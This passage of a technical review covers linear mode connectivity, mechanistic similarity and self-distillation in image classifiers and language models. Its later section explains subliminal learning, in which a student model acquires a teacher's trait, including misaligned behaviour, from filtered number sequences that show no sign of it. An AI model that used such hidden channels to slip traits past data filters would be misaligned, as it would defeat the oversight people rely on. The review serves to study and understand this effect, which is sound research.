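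On CIFAR-10, either term removed most of the reliance on the box. The barrier term mattered much more on CIFAR-100. Without it, the network followed the box on 88.9% of swapped pictures, compared with 21.2% for the full method. Even the full method did not eliminate the shortcut there, since accuracy was 66.7% with a correct box and 38.5% with none. On a third dataset, which pairs each photograph with a picture of clothing as the cue, the barrier term alone taught the network to avoid the class that the cue indicated. Accuracy was therefore 74.6% without the cue but 28.2% with a correct one. Forcing a barrier can change a network's mechanism without producing the one the experimenter wants.

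Research on language models also suggests that fine-tuning reuses much of what is already in the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning mostly made shallow edits to existing representations and circuits. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how readily models follow a cue that points to one answer letter, and presents post-training as tuning a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. The evidence for continuity is mixed, however. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. Across 15 checkpoints of five models, the most cue-focused head's attention to the letter had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the model followed the cue. For a head picked once on the pretrained base and tracked through later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47. The same kind of mechanism may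 persist but move to other heads.

### The conjecture and its converse

Based on these experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjectured that two trained networks are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as the reordering of units. No general proof exists, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes the claim as a conjecture.

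An argument that a shared base gives teacher and student the same mechanism has two steps. The first is that a shared base means there is no loss barrier between them, and the second is that having no barrier means they have the same mechanism. The second step is the converse of the conjecture, so it could be false even if the conjecture is true.

A simple case shows how the converse fails. Let $s$ be a score for the animal's shape and $b$ a score for the background, with both equal to the correct answer $y$ on every training picture. One network outputs $s$ and the other outputs $b$. A fraction $t$ of the way between them, the output is

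$$(1-t)\,s + t\,b = (1-t)\,y + t\,y = y$$

The loss is zero along the whole line, but the two networks give opposite answers on a picture of a cow on a beach, where $s = 1$ and $b = -1$.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for linear models but doubt that it matters in practice. They argue that gradient descent tends to learn all equally simple attributes together, so two trained networks would rarely split them this way. That argument is weaker for a teacher and student fine-tuned on different data, which could make them rely on the same attributes to different degrees.

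They also proved that two networks with one hidden layer cannot be linearly connected, however their units are ordered, if they rely on attributes of different complexity. An attribute's complexity is roughly the number of thresholds needed to separate the classes. The proof uses the fact that a straight line of zero loss requires corresponding hidden units to switch on for the same inputs, which cannot happen if the networks divide up the inputs differently.

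Lubana and colleagues offer the theorem as support for their conjecture, but it proves a limited version of the converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier. This gives some support to a shared-base argument, because it rules out one kind of hidden difference between connected networks in a very simple setting. It does not rule out differences between attributes of equal complexity, as in the shape and background example.

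Their fine-tuning result does not depend on either direction of the implication. They inferred from the missing barrier that fine-tuning would preserve the shortcut, which again relies on the converse, but they also tested the networks on altered images and found that the shortcut survived.

### Connected networks that use different features

Evidence from networks trained on real data also suggests that two networks joined by a low-loss straight line may work differently. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and a copy of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaging the weights of the two gives a network that does better than either on unusual images. On a substantial share of those images, the averaged network was right although both CLIP and the fine-tuned copy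 were wrong.

They use a made-up example to explain how averaging two networks' scores can correct their mistakes. Suppose dogs in the training pictures are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. The test picture is a brown dog on grass. A network that uses shape and background gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it predicts cow. One that uses shape and fur gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it predicts camel. Their average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly predicts dog. The correction works because the networks use different features and therefore make different mistakes.

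Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each answer supported this account for the CLIP pair. Heat maps are weaker evidence than interventions on single attributes, so Lin and colleagues did not show that the pair fails the formal test of mechanistic similarity. The pair is still an example of two networks whose weights average well even though they appear to rely on different features.

Language models can differ more obviously in behaviour. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixes the weights of an Instruct model, which answers directly, with those of a Thinking model, which reasons at length first. The mixtures work well despite this difference.

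Networks in the same basin are still more alike on average. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained copies of a network on different subsets of a dataset or on different kinds of satellite image. Copies that ended in the same basin made the same mistakes more often than copies that did not. But some simple fully connected networks were linearly connected even though they were nearly orthogonal, and accuracy could fall by up to 15% along the line even when the loss barrier was small. The absence of a barrier is therefore some evidence that two networks are similar, but it is a poor substitute for testing their similarity directly.

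### Barriers that may not reflect different mechanisms

The conjecture is hard to test because nobody can try every symmetry. Lubana and colleagues expected symmetries other than reordering to matter little, but later work on transformers gives reason to doubt this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses a richer set of symmetries to reduce or remove the barriers between them, as Li and Shen did for the Pythia models with learned rotations. Someone who had tried only matching by weights would have wrongly concluded that those models could not be connected and, under the conjecture, that they were mechanistically dissimilar.

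Width causes a similar difficulty. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) matched pairs of ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Large barriers remained after matching at the ordinary width and at twice that width, whereas earlier work had removed the barriers between much wider networks. If the matching was good enough, the conjecture implies that the two networks in each of these narrower pairs rely on different attributes. Alternatively, the barriers may remain because the average of two narrow networks lacks the capacity to do what both networks do.

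Hepburn and colleagues also found barriers between deep image classifiers that were highly similar by standard measures. Those measures do not test invariance to particular attributes, so the finding is suggestive but not a counterexample. The adding and comparing networks are closer to a counterexample, because they are mechanistically similar by definition, yet no reordering or rescaling of their units removes the barrier between them. However, they are hand-built, and Lubana and colleagues limit their claim to networks that ordinary training finds.

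### One base, several basins

The other step in the shared-base argument is that models fine-tuned from the same base have no loss barrier between them, which is usually true. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to fine-tuning changing the weights only slightly, which tends to keep a model in its base's basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found exceptions in BERT, an early pretrained language model, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*.

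The study compared 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 fine-tuned on QQP, a task of spotting duplicate questions. All copies started from the same pretrained weights. Within each task, they differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of a new output layer. Another 48 copies, fine-tuned on CoLA to judge grammar, differed only in data order.

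Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of copies, and used these measurements to sort the copies into clusters. They tested the clusters on ordinary examples and on examples designed to expose shortcuts. For MNLI, the latter are sentence pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", which have nearly the same words but different meanings.

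| Task and test | Score | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, misleading word overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary examples | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, reordered words | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, familiar sources | Correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources | Correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

F1 combines the share of duplicates the model finds with the share of its reported duplicates that are real. The correlation is between the model's grammar judgements and the correct ones. Higher is better in every row.

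The copies split most clearly into two clusters on MNLI. The twelve copies in the smaller cluster mostly ignored word order, while those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammatical structure. Aligning the copies' units left them in their existing order, so the loss barriers probably didn't arise because the copies had the same units in a different order. More fine-tuning didn't bring the clusters together either. In the QQP runs, copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in.

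The larger MNLI cluster avoided the shortcut better than the smaller one, but copies in both usually fell for the misleading pairs, scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores within the larger cluster had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so copies in the same basin also differed considerably in how much they relied on word overlap. The QQP result is weaker because the clusters differed more clearly in ordinary scores than in scores on reordered questions, so they may partly reflect how well each copy learned the task. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single copy, which did better than all the others on new sources.

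The split also depends on the base model and how it is fine-tuned. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, showed no clear clusters and did better on the misleading pairs. Training BERT's new output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest of the network also largely removed the clusters. Loss barriers along the straight line may not be the best explanation, since the distance between two copies' weights predicted their behaviour about as well.

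These results show that a shared base does not always fix the mechanism. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI could learn at least two strategies, and chance events during fine-tuning decided which one each copy learned. Juneja and colleagues conclude that pretraining may steer fine-tuned models towards a small set of basins rather than a single one. A distilled language model usually keeps its base's trained output layer, which removes one source of chance that affected the MNLI and QQP copies. However, the CoLA outlier suggests that data order alone can still separate two models with the same base.

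## How close to the teacher must a student start in order to copy it?

The BERT copies learned from labels, which more than one strategy can fit. A distilled student has a narrower target, the outputs of one network. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect match is always possible. Experiments with image classifiers show that training often fails to find this match, and that success can depend on the student's starting weights.

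### Starting part of the way to the teacher

Stanton and colleagues studied this with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They first had to remove a source of mismatch unrelated to the starting point. ResNets normally use batch normalization, which rescales activations with averages taken over many images and stores those averages for later use, so two networks with identical weights can give different answers if their stored averages differ. They replaced it with layer normalization, which handles each image separately and stores no averages, so a student with the teacher's weights would always give the teacher's answers.

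A student that started from random weights and trained for 300 epochs agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the training images. It had been trained to match the teacher on these same images, so the problem was not a lack of examples. Training for 5,000 epochs raised agreement only to 83.3%, with the last 4,000 adding about two points. At that rate, full agreement would take more than 30,000 further epochs. Switching to Adam, another common optimizer, lowered agreement.

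They then started the student closer to the teacher, at $\lambda\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\theta_{\text{random}}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student settled in a different basin from the teacher and still disagreed with it on many images. With $\lambda$ at 0.375 or above, the loss fell to its lowest possible value and agreement on the training images jumped to nearly 100%.

We would expect such a sudden change at the edge of a basin. A student that starts inside the basin descends to the teacher, while one that starts outside settles in some other minimum. The edge is surprisingly far from the teacher, since at $\lambda = 0.375$ the student still has 62.5% of the distance to cover. The exact figure comes from three runs of one small architecture on one dataset, and it probably depends on the network and the task.

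On easier tasks, the student does not need to start close to the teacher. Stanton and colleagues also distilled a LeNet-5 that classifies handwritten digits, and a student trained on enough images agreed with it on over 99% of test images. In Frankle and colleagues' splitting experiments, LeNet was the only network whose copies stayed linearly connected without any shared training.

On harder tasks, extra data helps a student match its teacher less than starting close to the teacher does. When Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set of a ResNet-56 student, its agreement with the teacher on test images rose but stayed below 80%. Its agreement on the training images fell to 95% with 50,000 synthetic images. More images specify the teacher's function more fully but also make the loss harder to minimise.

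### The teacher's seed is not close enough

The mixture experiment gives the student part of the teacher's *final* weights. Stanton and colleagues also tried the teacher's *initial* weights, the ones it had before any training. They ran ten trials of each kind and compared the networks on test images:

| Student starts from | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence | CKA, first stage | CKA, second stage | CKA, third stage |
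|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights | 77.2% | 0.836 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.885 |
| The teacher's initial weights | 77.1% | 0.838 | 0.951 | 0.937 | 0.890 |

The shared seed did not bring the student's outputs closer to the teacher's. CKA, which compares activations, rose slightly at every stage, which Stanton and colleagues interpret as a small increase in alignment, but this increase is uncertain. In the first stage, CKA rose by 0.012 and the spread between trials was 0.017, so the rise has a standard error of about 0.008 if the trials were independent. The rises in the later stages are weaker still.

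This result fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that early training magnifies tiny differences. Stanton and colleagues did not try starting the student from a checkpoint partway through the teacher's training, so their results do not show how much shared training would be enough.

### Starting near a teacher that knows nothing

A good start could help a student either by leading it to the teacher's solution or by making training go better. An untrained teacher separates these effects because it has no solution worth copying. In *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) used a network with fixed random weights as the teacher. The student learned to match the teacher's meaningless outputs on ordinary photographs, without labels or altered versions of the images.

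To see whether the student had learned anything useful, they froze most of it and trained a single linear layer on its activations to predict the real labels. The accuracy of that layer, called probing accuracy, measures how easily the classes can be read from the activations. They did the same for the teacher and for the raw pixels:

| Dataset and network | Raw pixels | Random teacher | Student |
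|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 39.0% | 35.5% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 39.0% | 36.6% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 14.1% | 11.6% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 14.1% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 31.5% | 24.2% | 40.6% |
| STL-10, VGG-11 | 31.5% | 24.7% | 46.2% |

Probes on the student were more accurate than probes on its teacher or on the raw pixels in every case. These accuracies are far below those of normally trained classifiers, but they cannot come from class information in the teacher, because it contains none. Training on more photographs gave better students, and training on random noise gave no improvement. Students trained on one image collection also did well when probed on others.

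These students started almost exactly at the teacher's weights. Sarnthein and colleagues then varied the start by mixing in fresh random weights $\tilde\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\tilde\theta}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

The divisor keeps the overall size of the weights constant. The locality parameter $\alpha$ is the share of fresh weights, so a higher $\alpha$ corresponds to a lower $\lambda$. Results were much the same for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.6. Above 0.6, students learned more slowly and their probing accuracy fell, but even a student with entirely fresh weights ($\alpha = 1$) clearly beat its teacher.

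An $\alpha$ of 0.6 leaves the teacher a share of 0.4, close to the 0.375 at which Stanton's students began to copy. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the two experiments measure different things. Stanton's students ended at the teacher when they started close enough, whereas Sarnthein's moved away from it. Even a student that started very near its random teacher, where the imitation loss is nearly zero, travelled a considerable distance and settled in a different minimum, with a visible barrier in between.

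It is not fully clear why the student leaves a nearly perfect match with its teacher. Batch normalization could cause a mismatch between identical networks, as in Stanton's experiments, but the VGG-11 student also left, and that network had no batch normalization. Adam may contribute, because it rescales gradients and can take sizeable steps even when the gradients are small. Sarnthein and colleagues point to the shape of the loss surface. The teacher sits in a lopsided valley, steep on one side and gentle on the other, and the gentle side leads to a region of high probing accuracy. They found no such valley around students that started far away, and those students also had more trouble reducing the loss.

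Starting near the teacher therefore helped these students learn useful features but did not make them faithful copies. It also put them in a more stable part of weight space. When Sarnthein and colleagues trained several copies of one student on real labels in different orders, the copies ended in roughly the same loss basin. Copies that started from the original random weights ended up separated by large loss barriers. In this respect, distillation from a random teacher had the same effect as the first stage of ordinary training.

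An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a student inherited something from its trained teacher, because part of the improvement may come from matching another network, regardless of what that network has learned.

### Why a fresh start can be useful

A student that copies its teacher perfectly cannot outperform it, so a start that prevents perfect copying may be an advantage when the aim is better accuracy. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers but a new random seed. The table gives their error rates on CIFAR-100 for four versions of DenseNet, an image classifier. The two middle columns show students of the same teacher with different seeds. In the last column, the student saw the teacher's probabilities for the less likely classes in shuffled order.

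| DenseNet version | Teacher | Student, one seed | Student, another seed | Shuffled probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.61% | 17.84% |
| 90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.62% | 17.43% |
| 80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.26% | 16.84% |
| 80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.13% | 16.34% |

Every student beat its teacher. The first row shows that the seed alone can change the error by 0.66 points, so the size of any one gain is uncertain. Shuffling destroys the information about which classes look alike, yet the students trained with it kept between a quarter and three fifths of the first student's gain. As with the random teacher, some of the benefit does not depend on the details of what the teacher learned.

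Furlanello and colleagues also tried to tie the students more closely to their teachers, by giving them the teacher's first and last layers or by penalising differences in activations. These students consistently did slightly worse than those trained on outputs alone. Self-distillation helped less reliably on the easier CIFAR-10, where three of the eight students did worse than their teachers. Small language models improved only when they trained on the real text as well as the teacher's outputs.

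Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer an explanation for these gains in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They assume that each class has several features, any of which is enough to recognise it. A car, for instance, can be recognised by its wheels, headlights or windows. In their simplest case, each class has two features, and most images show both, but a share $\mu$ clearly show only one.

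A network soon learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify most of the images. Those images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining images are too few for the network to learn the second feature from, so it memorises them instead. It then misclassifies new images that show only the feature it missed. These make up half of the single-feature images, so the error is $\mu/2$. The random initial weights determine which feature the network learns for each class.

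Now take a teacher and a student with independent seeds. For any class, they have learned different features with probability one half. If the student picks up the teacher's features and keeps its own, it knows both features for half the classes and makes no errors on them. On the other half it gains nothing. Its error becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{\mu}{2} = \tfrac{\mu}{4}$$

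If 20% of images show only one feature, self-distillation cuts the error from 10% to 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer network with many classes. If $\mu$ is the fraction of images that show only one feature, the error falls from at least $0.49\mu$ to at most $0.26\mu$.

The student can learn the missing feature from images it already classifies correctly, because the teacher also assigns small probabilities to other classes. Suppose the headlights in a picture of a car look slightly like a cat's eyes. A teacher that recognises cats by their eyes gives "cat" a small probability for this picture. A student that recognises cats by their ears gives it none, and has to learn about eyes to match the teacher.

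In the proof, the student first trains on labels from its own seed and only then begins to imitate the teacher. If its weights were the same as the teacher's, the imitation loss would have no gradient and the student would learn nothing new. A student with the teacher's seed should gain nothing either, since in this model the initial weights alone decide which features a network learns. Stanton and colleagues, however, found that students with the teacher's seed were as accurate as the rest. But their students imitated the teacher from the first step, so they couldn't first learn their own features from labels. In deep networks, the order of the data and other chance events probably also affect which features are learned.

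The experiments in the same paper fit the theory fairly well. On CIFAR-100, a single ResNet-28-2 reached 76.4% accuracy, a self-distilled one 78.1%, and one distilled from an ensemble of ten networks 79.0%. The one extra set of features from self-distillation therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from distilling the ten-network ensemble.

In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested whether a student's own student does better still, as it should if each student adds its own features to those it learns from its teacher. A ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.57% to 95.80% in the first round, then fell to 95.58% in the second and was 95.62% in the third. They also found that an ensemble of independently trained networks beat one made from successive generations of students. With stronger image augmentation, however, two of their three ResNet-18 settings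 improved in every round. The changes were mostly around a tenth of a point, about the size of the variation between runs, so the evidence against the theory is modest.

Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this for the first round. But on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, accuracy rose from 95.23% to 95.94% in the first round even though the minimum was sharper by both of their measures. Neither account explains all the results, and the random-teacher experiments suggest that the training process itself also contributes.

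A student can have something to learn even without a new seed. In *Learning from Stochastic Teacher Representations Using Student-Guided Knowledge Distillation*, Aslam, Martinez and colleagues (2025) start the student from the teacher's trained weights and add variety through dropout, which randomly switches off some of the teacher's units. Each pass through the teacher then gives slightly different activations for the same input. The method discards the versions least similar to the student's own activations, averages the rest, and trains the student on that average and the real labels. The student can serve as the standard of comparison only because it starts with the teacher's trained weights. It therefore lacks the independent set of features on which Allen-Zhu and Li's argument relies, so any variety has to come from within one network.

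### Language models that teach themselves

Recent language-model training takes the closest possible start, using the same model as student and teacher, and makes the teacher different by giving it more information. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the student attempts a task and the teacher scores the attempt token by token. The teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback on an earlier failure. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the student's prompt contains only the problem, and the teacher's also contains a reference solution.

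*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes the two distributions as

$$q_T(a \mid s, z) = \pi_{\bar\theta}(a \mid \mathrm{Hint}(s, z)), \qquad p_\theta(a \mid s) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token, $z$ is the extra information, and $\pi$ is the language model. Gradients flow only through the student's weights $\theta$, not through the teacher's weights $\bar\theta$. The loss is a forward KL divergence in which no single token can contribute more than 0.05. Even when $\theta$ and $\bar\theta$ are equal, the loss is usually above zero because only the teacher's prompt includes $z$. The student learns to answer without $z$ as the model would with it.

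How far training moves a model from its starting weights depends on the method. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) compares self-distillation, in which the model is its own teacher, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The self-distilled model ended 5.1 times as far from the base (1.97 against 0.39). The paper attributes this to the amount of feedback, since self-distillation gives a target at every token, while GRPO gives one score per attempt and penalises departures from the base. The distance also varies within self-distillation. Adding a second target, which the model computes without hindsight, cut it from 1.97 to 0.57 without much change in the direction the weights moved.

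Studies of on-policy distillation from a separate teacher give context for that movement. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The rotation in the table is how far training turned the main directions in which one typical layer's weight matrix acts.

| Training method | Weights left unchanged | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
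| Fine-tuning on fixed text | 8.1% | Above 10° |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | About 1° |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.2% | Below 0.5° |

"Unchanged" here means identical at the precision of the saved weights, which rounds away very small differences. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) uses another common definition, which counts a weight as unchanged if it moves by less than one millionth, and warns that a high count does not mean the weights stayed exactly the same.

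*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) measures the total change in a model's weights relative to their starting size. In one matched comparison on a Qwen-based reasoning model, on-policy distillation changed the weights by 0.049% and fine-tuning on fixed text changed them by 0.83%. The student's weights changed little even when the teacher's weights had changed unusually much during its own training. A student can therefore learn from its teacher's outputs without following the teacher's path through weight space.

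These figures allow a rough comparison with Stanton's threshold. If the random weights in the mixture were unrelated to the teacher's, a student at $\lambda = 0.375$ started at a distance of at least 62.5% of the size of the teacher's weights. A language model fine-tuned as in the comparison above would be 0.83% away from its base, less than one-seventieth of that distance. By this measure, a student that starts from its teacher's base is well within the range in which the image classifiers could copy their teachers. But the width of a basin may be very different in a large transformer, and weight distance was a poor guide to similarity among the X-ray classifiers.

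## Why can a student pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it?

Self-distillation experiments measure how well a student copies its teacher on the task in the training data. In subliminal learning, the student also picks up a trait that the training data do not show. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and several later papers restate their results.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A language model is told to love owls and then writes number sequences. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait. A second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the remaining numbers without the instruction, also comes to prefer owls. According to the forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the model was GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour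 by fine-tuning a student on a misaligned model's written reasoning.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a preference for cats. They fine-tuned the student on up to 10,000 number lists, then asked it ten questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. The student's answer contained "cat" 91.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the original model. A control student, fine-tuned on lists from a teacher that had not been instructed to prefer cats, said "cat" 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

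According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the effect. The signal in the lists is therefore not a simple code in which certain numbers stand for owls, since such a code would survive a change of order. But Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies alone carry much of the signal in small Pythia models.

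In the original tests, the preference did not pass to students built on a different base from the teacher's. This suggested that a shared base was essential, though later experiments found exceptions. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared base could matter.

### One small step from a shared start

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start. Training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + D$, while the student is still at $\theta_0$. Now take any input $x$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output on $x$ for a small change in each weight. If $D$ is small, the teacher's outputs on $x$ differ from the student's by about $JD$. With half the squared difference as the imitation loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, one step of gradient descent moves the student by

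$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\mathsf T} J D$$

The inner product of the two displacements is

$$D \cdot \Delta = \eta\, D^{\mathsf T} J^{\mathsf T} J D = \eta\, \|JD\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's displacement, whatever the input. The product is zero only when $JD = 0$, which means the teacher's training had no first-order effect on its outputs for $x$. With several inputs, the student's step is a sum of such terms, so the result still holds. The result also holds for the KL divergence between softmax probabilities. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives that $J^{\mathsf T}J$ then becomes $J^{\mathsf T}\Lambda J$, where $\Lambda$ is a covariance matrix and so cannot make the product negative.

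To see what this means for a trait, suppose that the teacher took one small step of size $\alpha$ to reduce its own training loss $L_T$, so that $D = -\alpha \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes $L_T$ by about

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta = -\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, D \cdot \Delta = -\tfrac{\eta}{\alpha}\, \|JD\|^2 \le 0$$

If $L_T$ is low for a model that prefers owls, then training the student to imitate the teacher on number lists lowers the student's $L_T$ or leaves it unchanged. The guarantee applies to $L_T$ because the gradient of $L_T$ produced $D$. It doesn't apply to other behaviours, because their gradients may point in different directions.

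The proof relies on the shared start to ensure that the difference between the two models' outputs comes entirely from $D$ and that the gradient of $L_T$ at the student's weights is the one the teacher followed. It does not require $\theta_0$ to be a trained model, so it applies whether the models share a random seed or a base model.

### A worked example

In a model with two weights, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the teacher starts at $(0,0)$ and learns to output 1 on the input $(1,0)$, which moves its weights to $(1,0)$. The student never trains on that input. Instead, the student takes one training step, at a learning rate of 0.5, to imitate the teacher's output of 1 on the input $(1,1)$. The table compares a student that also starts at $(0,0)$ with two that start elsewhere.

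| Student starts at | Output on (1, 1) | Weights after the step | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | From 0 to 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | From 0 to 0.5 |
| (2, −3) | From −1 to 1 | (3, −2) | From 2 to 3 |
| (0, 3) | From 3 to 1 | (−1, 2) | From 0 to −1 |

In the first row, the student's output is too low by 1, so the step is $0.5 \times 1 \times (1,1) = (0.5, 0.5)$. After their steps, all three students match the teacher on $(1,1)$. On $(1,0)$, where the teacher's answer is 1, the first student moves halfway to that answer and the other two move away from it.

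The two unrelated students go wrong for different reasons. The student at $(2,-3)$ moves by $(1,1)$, which has a positive inner product with $D$, but its output on $(1,0)$ was already too high, so moving along $D$ increases the error. Moving along $D$ would help the student at $(0,3)$, but its starting weights make its output on $(1,1)$ too high, and correcting that moves it by $(-1,-1)$, against $D$.

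All three students' weights also move closer to the teacher's. The first student's distance falls from 1 to 0.71, and each of the others' falls from 3.16 to 2.83. So a student's weights can move closer to its teacher's while its behaviour on a given input becomes less like the teacher's.

If each student takes another step on a second imitation input, $(1,-1)$, where the teacher outputs 1, all three arrive exactly at $(1,0)$. In this model, the starting point affects the final weights only if the imitation data don't fully determine them. In a large network, many sets of weights can fit the same imitation data, so an unrelated student may match the teacher on all of it without ending at the teacher's weights.

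### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network has ten class outputs, one per digit, and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. Both sets depend on the same hidden layers. The teacher is trained to classify digits using only its class outputs, but its auxiliary outputs also change because training changes the hidden layers.

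The student starts from the weights the teacher had before training and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training uses no digits, labels or class outputs. Its own class outputs are then tested on real digits.

Li and colleagues ran this experiment with a single hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. Their teacher reached 96.4% accuracy.

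| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Starts from the teacher's initial weights | 75.16% |
| The same, with both output layers frozen | 73.11% |
| The same, with the hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Starts from the teacher's initial weights, no training | 8.37% |
| Starts from different initial weights | 9.52% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. With the hidden layer frozen, training could not affect the student's class outputs, so it had to score the same as the untrained student. The result with frozen output layers is more informative because it shows that changes to the hidden layer account for nearly all the transfer.

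The digit models share only a seed, whereas the owl models share a trained base. The seed has a large effect on the digit student, but Stanton and colleagues found that sharing the teacher's seed did not make a student's predictions match the teacher's more closely. One reason for the difference is that their students were tested on the same outputs they were trained on. The digit student's class outputs receive no training, so if they start from a different seed, they cannot map the hidden layer to the right digits, even if that layer has become a perfect copy of the teacher's.

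Small digit classifiers are also unusually stable, as LeNet was in Frankle and colleagues' splitting experiments, so the digit result is poor evidence that a shared seed would have the same effect in a large model.

Li and colleagues call a shared starting point a strict prerequisite for transfer, but their control changes the hidden layer and both output layers together, so it cannot show which of them has to match. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found transfer when only the output layers matched.

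### How the signal reaches the class outputs

The theorem concerns weights and the overall loss. Li and colleagues instead follow the effect of one imitation step on the student's prediction for a single digit. Let $g(x)$ be the values of the last hidden layer, so that the class outputs are $W_z\, g(x)$ and the auxiliary outputs are $W_h\, g(x)$. For a digit $x_o$ and a noise image $x_u$, they define the kernel

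$$K = J_g(x_o)\, J_g(x_u)^{\mathsf T}$$

where $J_g$ holds the derivatives of the hidden values with respect to the weights below them. The kernel measures how far a weight update made for the noise image also changes the hidden values for the digit.

Suppose that the teacher took one step on the digit, with learning rate $\eta_T$, and the student takes one step on the noise image. If $\nabla_z \ell_T$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its class outputs, the student's class outputs for the digit change by about

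$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla_z \ell_T, \qquad M = W_z K W_h^{\mathsf T}$$

The factor $M^{\mathsf T}$ describes how the teacher's lesson about the digit altered its auxiliary outputs on noise. The factor $M$ describes how matching those outputs alters the student's class outputs. With a shared start, the two are transposes of each other, which makes the product positive semidefinite: for any vector $v$,

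$$v^{\mathsf T} M M^{\mathsf T} v = \|M^{\mathsf T} v\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the student's class outputs never move against the direction that lowers the loss on that digit. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the two factors are no longer transposes of each other, and the difference between the starting weights adds another term, so the outputs can move with or against that direction.

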